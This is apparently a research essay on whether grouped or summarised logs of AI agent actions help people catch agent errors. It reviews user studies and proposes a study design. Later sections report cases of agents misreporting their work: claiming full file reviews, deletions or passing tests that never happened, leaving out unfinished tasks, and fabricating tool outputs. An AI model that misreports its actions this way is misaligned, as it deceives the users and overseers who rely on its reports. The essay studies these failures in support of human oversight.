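An interface can make people more confident in their decisions whether or not it helps them decide correctly. In the DiLLS study by Sheng and colleagues, participants were more confident with the layered view than with the log, and one said the layers made the diagnosis feel more systematic. But the study had no answer key, so nobody could tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

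Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of the Magentic-UI interface, with 12 participants in each, and could check participants' judgments against correct answers. In the last study, adding a checklist to the full trace appeared to make people more confident, but they did not catch more wrong answers.

### The aquarium task

The researchers first watched people use the existing interface, in which a collapsed plan step shows a summary in place of its actions. Participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

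Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. Most often, in six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them then got the right answer. The other tasks went better, with wrong results in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and one of nine pizza orders. The failed pizza order was the one in which the log listed three added items but the cart held two.

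These figures measure how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result, not how often participants noticed errors. Participants could change the plan, try again or take over the browser, so someone could notice an error and still fail to fix it. The study also had no raw log for comparison.

Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five of the six relevant recipes and considered that good enough. A better log would not have changed either decision unless it persuaded the participant that the problem mattered.

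### Why a reasonable process can mislead

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter summaries and asked 12 people, eight of them from the earlier study, to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. The full trace was available beside each summary. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
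|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, as boxes joined by arrows | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 s |
| Citation | The answer and a short account of how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 s |
| Specification | The requirements the answer must meet and the assumptions the agent made | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 s |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide, and the researchers counted this as correct on tasks where they considered it valid.

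The ranking is unreliable because each design was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers per design. One unusually obvious error among the Specification tasks, or one unusually subtle error among the Flowchart tasks, could explain much of the difference. Participants also took longest with Specification and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation. Some found that Specification included too little information about what the agent had done, and participants may have caught more errors because they went back to the trace for it.

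When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

This reasoning fails when an agent follows a sensible plan but carries out one of its steps badly. In the invoice run, finding the invoices, moving them and sharing the folder was the right process. But a flowchart of those three steps would look the same whether the agent gave access to Dana alone or to anyone with the link. A reader who compares the flowchart with what she would have done herself learns only that the plan was sound.

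The same comparison works well when the plan is faulty. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the task required the agent to check whether a review's author had a child, and the agent never did. This fits the DiLLS results, where the layered view helped most with faulty planning and skipped actions. Intent-level steps may therefore help people judge a plan but make them too confident that the agent carried it out correctly.

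The presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the relevant information appeared to be there. Others did not open all the screenshots behind a claim, or missed something but believed they had checked thoroughly.

### A checklist added to the trace

For the final study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The assumptions were choices the user had not specified, such as picking the most common breed for a question about dogs. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots.

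The comparison interface showed the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, with all of the agent's text and screenshots. The new interface added a checklist, highlighting, links to websites and a short summary of the agent's path. The study therefore did not compare a grouped log with a raw log, and its results do not isolate the effect of the checklist.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the trace alone and four with the checklist. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. Accuracy was 72.9% with the trace alone and 77.1% with the checklist, while average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60.

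The paper does not report how many errors participants caught, but we can calculate this from its averages. Participants made 48 decisions with each interface, 24 of them about wrong answers. An accuracy of 72.9% means 35 correct decisions, and 77.1% means 37. Nobody using the checklist rejected a sound answer, so 24 of the 37 correct decisions were acceptances and the other 13 were caught errors.

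When participants rejected sound answers with the trace alone, their confidence averaged 1.50 (standard deviation 0.71). Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, would produce those figures. If there were only two such rejections, participants accepted 22 sound answers and again caught 13 errors.

| Decision | Trace alone: number | Trace alone: mean confidence | With checklist: number | With checklist: mean confidence |
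|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer caught | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Sound answer accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Sound answer rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

The counts are calculated, and the confidence ratings come from the paper. Combining them reproduces the published overall averages for confidence, and the same counts also reproduce the published overall averages for time.

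Participants caught 54% of wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms. Those two decisions would raise d′ from about 1.5 to about 2.1 under the rule that replaces a false alarm rate of zero with 1/(2N), here 1 in 48. A reader who saw only the d′ values might think the checklist had greatly improved people's judgement.

### Confidence stopped being a warning

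The larger change was that, with the checklist, participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their confidence averaged 4.82 when wrong and 4.54 when right, compared with 3.31 and 4.49 with the trace alone (both trace-alone figures follow from the table).

The difference is clearest in the answers that participants accepted. With the trace alone, they were much more confident in the correct answers they accepted (5.05 on average) than in the wrong ones (3.64), so rechecking the ones they felt least sure about would have had a good chance of finding errors. With the checklist, average confidence was 4.71 for correct answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so low confidence no longer helped identify errors.

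Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks beside requirements the agent had not really met could have contributed to the higher confidence. One participant said a tick made the system look completely certain.

People may also have assumed the whole process was correct after finding that one part was. Nine participants checked things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and participants often missed errors elsewhere in the process.

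### How certain are these results?

The paper measures the rise in false confidence with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings and corrects for small samples. The averages, 4.82 and 3.64, differ by 1.18 points. Dividing that by the spread of about 1.34 gives 0.88, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, 0.8 or more is a large effect. But the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

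Even this interval may be too narrow. The calculation treats the two sets of 11 ratings as if they came from different people, although all 12 participants used both interfaces. The paper also reports intervals for nine effects on accuracy, time and confidence, and this is the only one that excludes zero. With nine intervals, one could easily exclude zero by chance. The interval for the overall rise in confidence is −1.19 to 2.51.

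The checklist may still have affected detection, even though the counts matched at 13. If we treat all decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in detection rates runs from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The paper's own interval for overall accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is also compatible with a large improvement.

Participants were free to use a web browser, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. This probably reduced the difference between the interfaces, since someone who looks up a price on the official website depends little on either one. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday life. Without the browser, the checklist's links might have helped more, but its ticks might also have misled more people.

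The time limit may also have affected the results. A timer turned red after five minutes, and the researchers gently reminded anyone who overlooked it. Participants averaged just under four minutes per answer, so most probably had time to decide, but some may have stopped before checking every requirement. When participants caught an error, they were about 41 seconds faster with the checklist. This would help someone who reviews many runs, but the interval for this effect also includes zero.

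### Explanations can increase agreement with a wrong AI

Research on AI explanations found a similar problem before computer-use agents became common. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong answer from an AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied overreliance with 1,626 people who judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

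Participants saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was a written argument for logic questions and highlighting of the words that had influenced the AI for reviews. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without the highlighting and 88% with it.

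Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the overall results were nearly tied. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also notes, in its review of other research, that explanations often make an AI seem more reliable even when the explanations are incorrect.

Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved people's accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily recognise most of the AI's mistakes on this task, so they learned to rely on it less. Explanations therefore don't always make people more compliant, and their effect may depend on whether readers can see the error for themselves.

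People can also prefer the less useful explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether plates of food contained more than a given share of fat. An AI recommended an answer and supported it with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the ingredients. Yet 65% of them placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it.

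In a separate experiment, participants only had to predict the AI's answer. They had the opposite preference and predicted equally well with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that prediction forces people to study an explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. The same could apply to quizzes and state predictions about agent logs.

Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect, because talking about an explanation makes them pay attention to it. Participants who compared Flowchart, Citation and Specification thought aloud, so they may have checked more carefully than people who review an agent's work in silence.

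In that study, however, preferences matched performance. Specification had the best average ranking of the three designs and Flowchart the worst, the same order as their detection rates. Preferences are therefore not always misleading, but researchers can only tell by measuring performance too.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

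Five studies with 731 people in total tested this. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones. Following a highlighted line and looking for a wall takes much less work than finding the exit of a 50-by-50 maze alone. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

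Some participants in these studies saw a written list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right", instead of a highlighted path. The list was almost a raw log of the route and contained the same path as the highlighted version. Participants with the list accepted more wrong suggestions in both medium and large mazes than those with the highlighted path. They did about as badly as people who had no explanation.

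The highlighted path, though, showed the moves on top of the walls they had to avoid, so a reader could see a violation without reconstructing the route. It did not group the moves by purpose. A label that did, such as "Went to the north exit", would have been quicker to read than either version, but it would not have helped anyone spot a violation.

Purpose labels in agent logs can have the same weakness, but showing an access setting beside the user's request would make the check itself easier.

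In the maze task, an even more obvious display turned the path blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The software had already found the error for them, so this result shows only that people will reject an answer they know is wrong.

The Magentic-UI checklist seems to have made some checks easier, but it did not help users catch more errors. One possible reason is that each item offered both a link to the evidence and a tick that summed it up, so users could accept the tick without the effort of following the link. Errors are also easier to recognise in a walled maze than on an open website, where the reader may not know which prices or sources the agent overlooked.

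### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the Magentic-UI checklist study. The closest recent experiment concerns the reasoning that language models produce before answering. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems together with an AI's answers. They chose problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve themselves.

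The study had five groups of 25 people, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones. One group saw the model's raw reasoning and another saw a summary of it, so the study directly compares a long record with a short one, which is rare.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
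| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that, compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted many more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones, while people who saw the summary accepted more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. These results do not fully support their conclusions that raw reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

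Calculating d′ from the table gives about 0.6 for the raw reasoning, 0.5 for the arguments for and against, 0.4 for the summary and 0.2 for the answer alone. Each value has a standard error of about 0.2, so the differences are too uncertain to rank the explanations. The results give no sign that summaries made people much better or much worse at catching errors than the raw reasoning did.

It does offer more evidence that people can find information helpful even when it doesn't help them judge correctly. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. They rated helpfulness after deciding, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

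*ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning with two visual arrangements of it and found that neither arrangement improved accuracy or raised confidence. Participants were right in 17 of 18 cases with the raw reasoning, and in 16 and 17 cases with the visual versions. Median confidence was 5, 4 and 5, respectively. The questions were so easy that accuracy had little room to improve, but the result shows that a tidier display does not always make people more confident.

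These studies are only indirect evidence about agent logs. The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer, whereas a reader can often check logged actions against files or settings.

### When is higher confidence earned?

Higher average confidence is not necessarily a fault. If a log helps someone find the decisive setting, she should be more confident in her decision than if she had guessed. A reviewer who doubts everything will waste time rechecking sound runs. People also make confident mistakes without summaries, as programmers did in most cases where they missed a silent defect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

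The ratings in the checklist study cannot show whether participants were overconfident in absolute terms, because 4.60 on a seven-point confidence scale cannot be compared directly with being right 77% of the time. The ratings do show that confidence increased mainly for incorrect decisions. Average confidence rose by 1.18 points when participants accepted wrong answers and by 0.69 points when they caught them, but fell by 0.34 points when they accepted sound answers.

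Whether confidence is justified also depends on what the person has checked. Suppose a reader of the invoice run opens the first group and confirms that the agent searched for last year's invoices. She has good reason to be more confident about the search, but she has learned nothing about access to the folder. A single confidence rating for the whole run would mix the two. Researchers could ask separately how sure she is that the right files moved and how sure she is about who can open them.

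A spreadsheet study suggests that people might gain justified confidence by following an agent's process. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants used PISTA, a tool that divides an agent's work into steps they can inspect as it proceeds. They reported trusting it more than the comparison tool because they could examine the reasoning behind each step. Two participants found it easier to spot gaps when the agent's sequence of steps matched how they would do the task themselves.

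In the Magentic-UI studies, a similar match led people to accept wrong answers. PISTA may have differed because its users could check each step while the agent was working, so they were comparing more than the general outline of the plan. One participant could see the agent turning a plain-language request into spreadsheet formulas. But these are participants' own accounts of their trust, which cannot establish that the trust was deserved.

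An interface can also give people good reasons to be less confident. One participant who compared the three summaries preferred Specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other designs made the result seem more certain than it was. In the aquarium task, a label such as "Calculated the family's savings" would have been accurate but given readers no reason to check the numbers. "Estimated the youth price because no official price was found" would have described the same step and shown them which number to check.

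## What happens when the summary itself is wrong or incomplete?

A label such as "Estimated the youth price" helps readers only if the agent did estimate it. When Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger, participants read only correct consequence statements. In everyday use, the agent or other software writes the summary, and either can get a fact wrong or leave out an important one.

### Two tests that are easy to confuse

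A study can show people an accurate summary of a run that went wrong, to test whether they recognise a problem when they read about it. It can also show them an inaccurate summary, to test whether they notice that it doesn't match what the agent did. The run behind an inaccurate summary can be good or bad, as these labels for the last step of the invoice run show:

| What the agent did | Accurate label | False label |
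|---|---|---|
| Gave access to Dana alone | "Gave only Dana access" | "Gave anyone with the link access" |
| Gave access to anyone with the link | "Gave anyone with the link access" | "Gave only Dana access" |

Suppose only Dana has access to the folder, but a reader refuses the run because the label wrongly shows that others do too. The reader has understood the label and applied the user's request correctly, but a study that recorded only refusals would count this as a false alarm. If the folder is open to anyone but labeled as restricted, the reader's approval would count as a missed problem, although she might have spotted it at once from an accurate label. To separate these cases, researchers can ask both whether the run is acceptable and whether the summary is accurate.

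### Omissions, wrong labels and wrong groups

A grouped log can hide the public link in at least three ways:

| Fault | What the grouped log shows | What the reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Actions 6–12 under "Shared the folder with Dana" | Nothing about access, unless she opens the step |
| Wrong label | Actions 6–12 under "Gave only Dana access" | A false answer, which action 9 contradicts if she opens the step |
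| Wrongly drawn group | Actions 3–10 under "Moved 11 invoices to Archive" and actions 11–12 under "Sent Dana the link" | Nothing about access, unless she opens the step about moving files |

If an agent shares a folder with Dana and others, the label "Shared the folder with Dana" is true but incomplete, and a reader may realise that they don't know who else has access. The false label "Gave only Dana access" leaves no such doubt, but it is easier to expose because it contradicts the log.

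The wrongly drawn group can mislead even a careful reader. Its labels are true and no action is missing, so checking each label against the log wouldn't reveal the error. A reader worried about sharing would probably open "Sent Dana the link", find a copied link and a message, and stop there. Such mistakes are plausible, since Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that misplaced boundaries caused most of the errors they inspected in MAP's method labels.

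Drill-down can correct these faults only if the groups still contain every action. If the software drops action 9 altogether, the reader can open every step without finding the public link.

### How much agents leave out of their reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measures how much of an agent's work appears in its final message to the user. It covers 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command.

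The researchers used a language model to split each final message into separate claims, then matched the claims to actions in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions)

It averaged 90.6% across the 5,115 sessions that had the necessary records, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this figure comes from how the researchers counted. Each claim could match only one action, so "Moved them to Archive" would get credit for one of the three actions it covers. The grouped log of the invoice run has three labels for 12 actions, so its omission rate would be at least 75% however good the labels were. Sessions had a median of 59 actions, and reports had a median of four claims. At those values, the omission rate is at least 93%, and the actual median was 94.9%.

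Omission is not a defect in itself, because a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. What matters is which actions are missing. Compare two summaries of the invoice run:

- "Searched for the invoices, moved them to Archive and messaged Dana."
- "Selected 11 of the 12 invoices, gave anyone with the link access and messaged Dana."

Both summaries mention three of the 12 actions, so both omit 75% of them, but only the one that includes the link and the count lets a user see the problems.

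Omission was also 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The paper's abstract reports no such connection. The difference is small and does not show whether the reports left out anything that would have helped the developer find the fault.

### Why a model reader is not a user study

The paper's other measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model each report and asked it to list the actions that the report implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the number of actions in each category with the log:

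F1 score = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions listed + actions in the log)

The mean score was 0.20, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log. The length of the report also limits this score. On a log of 59 actions, a model that turned four claims into four correct actions would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

A person might do better or worse than the model. The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, but a developer who reads "Fixed the login page" will assume the agent opened the relevant file, and she can also look at the code. But she may skim the report or accept it without considering what it implies.

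Even a perfect score would not show that someone understood the run, because the score doesn't measure whether they know the details of each action. Choosing "only Dana" and choosing "anyone with the link" would presumably belong to the same category, so a reader could reconstruct the categories perfectly without knowing who can open the folder.

### The claim check that failed

The researchers also tried to measure how many claims the log supported. Fixed rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the others. To check the model, the researchers coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

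| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the hand coding agreed on only 55 claims. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model was much too lenient, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The hand coding does not provide a replacement figure because the researchers chose the sample to cover each type of verdict, so it does not represent all claims.

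The same model supplied some of the matches used to calculate the omission figure. The researchers say a lenient model could only make omission look lower than it was, but this model was also sometimes too strict, rejecting seven supported claims. Still, with about four claims per report, neither type of error could change the average much.

According to the report in one hand-checked example, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. A reader who opened the log would have to notice that the test run was missing, which is harder than finding an action that contradicts the label.

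The paper also finds that reports resembled the agent's plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, but the measure partly produces this pattern by itself. It subtracts the report's overlap with the log from its overlap with the plan. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot overlap more with the plan than with the log. The difference can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, whatever the agent tends to write. If the pattern holds apart from this effect, labels based on these reports would be least reliable when something unexpected happened.

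### When agents report work they did not do

Better evidence of misleading reports comes from tasks where researchers know what the agent had to do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs with such false claims than in runs where they had opened every file.

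A reader who drills down into the log would not notice an unread file unless she compared the log with the list of required files. The summary could reveal the omission by stating "Read 14 of 15 files", just as a count reveals the missing invoice.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, describes both false and incomplete reports. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning up a Gmail account and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all eligible threads. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested items on Spotify but abandoned the removals, and its report listed the additions without mentioning the unfinished removals. These are selected cases, so they do not show how common such reports are.

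*Babysitting AI Agents* identified 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in Reddit posts, and 679 of them (10.3%) were about agents that misreported their own actions. One user learned only later that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files. This percentage does not measure how often agents misreport their actions, partly because users can complain only about false reports they have discovered. Participants in a survey of 73 agent users considered the most serious types of failure the hardest to notice, but the survey did not test whether they would notice them.

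### Experiments with deliberately wrong explanations

Hossain and colleagues call for a study testing whether reviewers notice errors and omissions in summaries. They warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. Two experiments on AI explanations offer indirect evidence about what such a study might find.

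In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings. Three groups received AI advice that was always correct. One of these groups also read correct explanations, and another read explanations that described features of a different style. Participants could click a button to see a description of each style and check the explanation against it.

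| Support | Accuracy with support | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 46.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 44.7% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 48.8% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 47.1% |

People given wrong explanations were 6.5 percentage points less accurate than people given correct ones (p = 0.021), but not clearly less accurate than people given advice alone. Trust hardly differed between the two groups given explanations.

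The advice in the experiment was always right, so every wrong answer meant the participant had rejected good advice. Some may have seen that the explanation was wrong and concluded that the advice was wrong too. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether people noticed the faulty explanations, so we can't tell from it how often this happened. For action logs, the closest equivalent is a faulty summary of a sound run. A user might likewise reject the run after finding one false label.

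The paper also concludes that wrong explanations harmed people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a later test without the AI, people who had read wrong explanations scored 63.3% and those who had read correct ones scored 72.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Even the people who had read wrong explanations scored higher than those who had never had the AI's help (51.3%).

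Even small errors in an explanation can matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI looked for a peak or a valley at one place in the curve, and an explanation highlighted that place. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting sideways so that it covered part of the right place and part of the curve beside it.

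| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would produce 50%. The drop in performance between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but at 70% overlap hardly anyone could use the explanation, even though it still covered most of the right area. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the overlap was complete.

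The shifted highlighting resembles a wrongly drawn group that includes only some of the relevant actions, along with some of their neighbours. But participants had no way to drill down, and the curves contained other peaks and valleys that looked just like the relevant one. A log reader can open the neighbouring step and will probably recognise "anyone with the link" if she finds it. The experiment shows that slightly misplaced guidance can be nearly useless when people cannot check it, but this may not hold when they can.

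### Testing faulty summaries of action logs

Researchers can run this test on action logs by keeping the run fixed and changing only the summary. Different groups of readers would see the public-link run with either an accurate summary or one containing one of the three faults. Other groups would see the sound run with summaries varied in the same way, to measure false alarms.

The raw actions have to come from the software that carried them out, because the agent's own account of them may be false. In one *AgentDecept* case, GLM 5.3 FlashX made up tool outputs and return numbers for an Amazon return. If the details beneath a false label came from the agent's own text, readers who opened the step would find made-up evidence supporting the label.

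Researchers should also present every summary as coming from the same source, so that readers cannot judge it by who wrote it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) did this by telling participants that an AI had written all the explanations, although people had written some. Participants learned of the deception afterwards.

The software should record which steps each reader opens before deciding. These invented results, for 100 readers of each version of the public-link run, show what drill-down can add to the detection rate:

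| Summary | Opened the step containing action 9 | Reported the public link |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30 | 80 |
| Omission | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong label | 20 | 15 |
| Wrongly drawn group | 5 | 4 |

Most readers given the accurate summary found the link without opening the step, so a low rate of drill-down does not necessarily mean readers were careless. Of the 80 readers who missed the link when the summary had the omission, 70 never opened the step and ten opened it but still did not report the problem. Better labels might help the 70, but the other ten needed help understanding what they had opened. This second kind of miss also occurs in practice, as some programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues misread evidence of a defect in front of them.

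A study needs to record which step readers open. With the wrongly drawn group, 30 readers might open "Sent Dana the link" to check the sharing, while only five open the step that contains the access setting. A researcher who counted how many people opened any step would conclude that these readers had checked as carefully as readers whose summary had the omission.

Testers also need to compare how often readers drill down in the faulty run and in the sound run. If "Shared the folder with Dana" appears in both, readers should open that step equally often, because they can't tell which run they are seeing. If they open it more often in the faulty run, something else, such as a longer list of actions, must have revealed the problem.

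Readers who choose to open a step may already be more careful, so catching more errors would not prove that opening the step helped. To test whether it helps, researchers could randomly assign some readers to see the same summary with the step already open.

They could also test a summary that includes a note about what wasn't checked. Adding "access setting not checked" to "Shared the folder with Dana" doesn't give readers the setting, but it shows them which step to open. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing such gaps, and their software has a separate "unknown" result for actions it lacks the evidence to judge.

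## What study would settle whether grouping helps?

None of the studies described so far isolates the effect of grouping a log's actions by purpose. Neither does *MUSE* (2026), which tests an interface for following data-analysis agents. Fifteen people each steered an agent through two tasks. Five used raw logs, five used layered summaries modelled on DiLLS, and five used MUSE. They produced a sound analysis in 5 of 10 tasks with the raw logs and in 9 of 10 with each of the other interfaces. But those two interfaces also displayed warnings about suspicious steps, which may explain the better results.

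### Four versions of one log

A study can separate the effects of grouping by giving different readers four versions of the same log:

| Version | What readers of the invoice run see |
|---|---|
| Raw log | All 12 actions in time order |
| Headed log | All 12 actions, under three group labels |
| Collapsed log | Three labels, each of which opens to show its actions |
| Labels only | Three labels that do not open |

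The headed log differs from the raw log only in having labels. The collapsed log has the same labels and actions as the headed log, but readers have to open a group to see its actions. Comparing the collapsed log with the labels alone shows how much readers gain from being able to open groups.

Comparing only two versions of the log could mislead designers. Suppose readers miss 35% of problems with the raw log, 25% with the headed log, 35% with the collapsed log and 55% with the labels alone. A study comparing the raw and collapsed logs would find no difference, because the labels would prevent as many misses as hiding the actions would cause. A study comparing the raw log with the labels alone would find that grouping does harm. Neither study would test the headed log, which works best in this example because it has the labels and keeps the actions visible.

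The labels must have the same wording in all three grouped versions. Accurate labels must not add facts that the log lacks, or the raw and headed logs won't give readers the same evidence. The headed log also breaks a long list into sections, which might help readers whatever the labels are. To test this, a fifth group of readers could see a log with the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.

### Runs, labels and time

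Grouping may matter little in a run of 10 actions and a great deal in a run of 200, so the study needs runs of about 10, 50 and 200 actions. Researchers also have to decide whether longer runs should have more groups or larger ones. With six actions per group, close to the *OSWorld-Pro* average for a subgoal, the runs would have about 2, 8 and 33 labels. If every run had three labels instead, each label in the longest run would cover about 67 actions.

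Half of the runs should contain a planted problem. Some should have accurate labels, and others should have one misleading label, with the problem either inside the mislabeled group or elsewhere. In the invoice run, the label "Gave only Dana access" would conceal the public link inside its group. If the missing invoice were the only problem, a reader who noticed that the same label was false would suspect the wrong step. Readers of the raw log see no labels, so their results show how hard each problem is to find without them.

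Each reader could judge 12 runs, one faulty and one sound for each combination of three lengths and two kinds of labelling (accurate or misleading). The position of the problem can vary between readers. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with a chronological log of up to 12 events took 38.6 seconds, or at least three seconds per event. At that pace, reading a raw log of 200 actions would take almost 11 minutes, and reading all 12 runs would take nearly an hour.

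In the *MUSE* study, all seven failed attempts used the full 30 minutes and no successful attempt did, so the raw logs may have slowed people down without misleading them. Researchers should therefore give some readers a fixed time for each run and let others stop when they like. The fixed limit would show how much people can learn from each version in the same time. Letting readers choose when to stop would show whether an easy-looking log makes them stop too early.

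After each run, readers would approve or refuse it, state their confidence and point to any problem, while the software recorded their time. Comprehension questions and state predictions should come after the last decision, so that they don't show readers what to look for. Comparing six outcomes across three pairs of neighbouring versions takes 18 tests, which at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if grouping had no effect. The researchers should name one main outcome in advance, such as the share of problems missed, and report false alarms beside it.

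### How many readers?

The best available figures for planning come from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log (32.5%) and 29 of 120 with the ledger (24.2%). For a difference between two rates, the number of decisions needed in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of missed problems. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the unrounded rates, each condition needs about 455 decisions about faulty runs.

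This assumes that all the decisions are independent. But a careless reader who misses one problem is more likely to miss the next, so six decisions by one person give less information than one decision each by six people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction for groups of learners, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

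In a study of log readers, m is the number of faulty runs each person judges, and the ICC is the correlation between one person's decisions. With six faulty runs per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. The study then needs about 683 decisions per condition. That takes 114 people per condition, or 456 people across all four.

Nobody knows what correlation to assume between repeated log-reading results from the same person. For example, *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* assumes 0.2 for repeated electrode insertions in the same patient. The table shows how many people each condition would need.

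| Faulty runs per person | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 114 | 152 |
| 12 | 80 | 122 |
| 24 | 63 | 107 |

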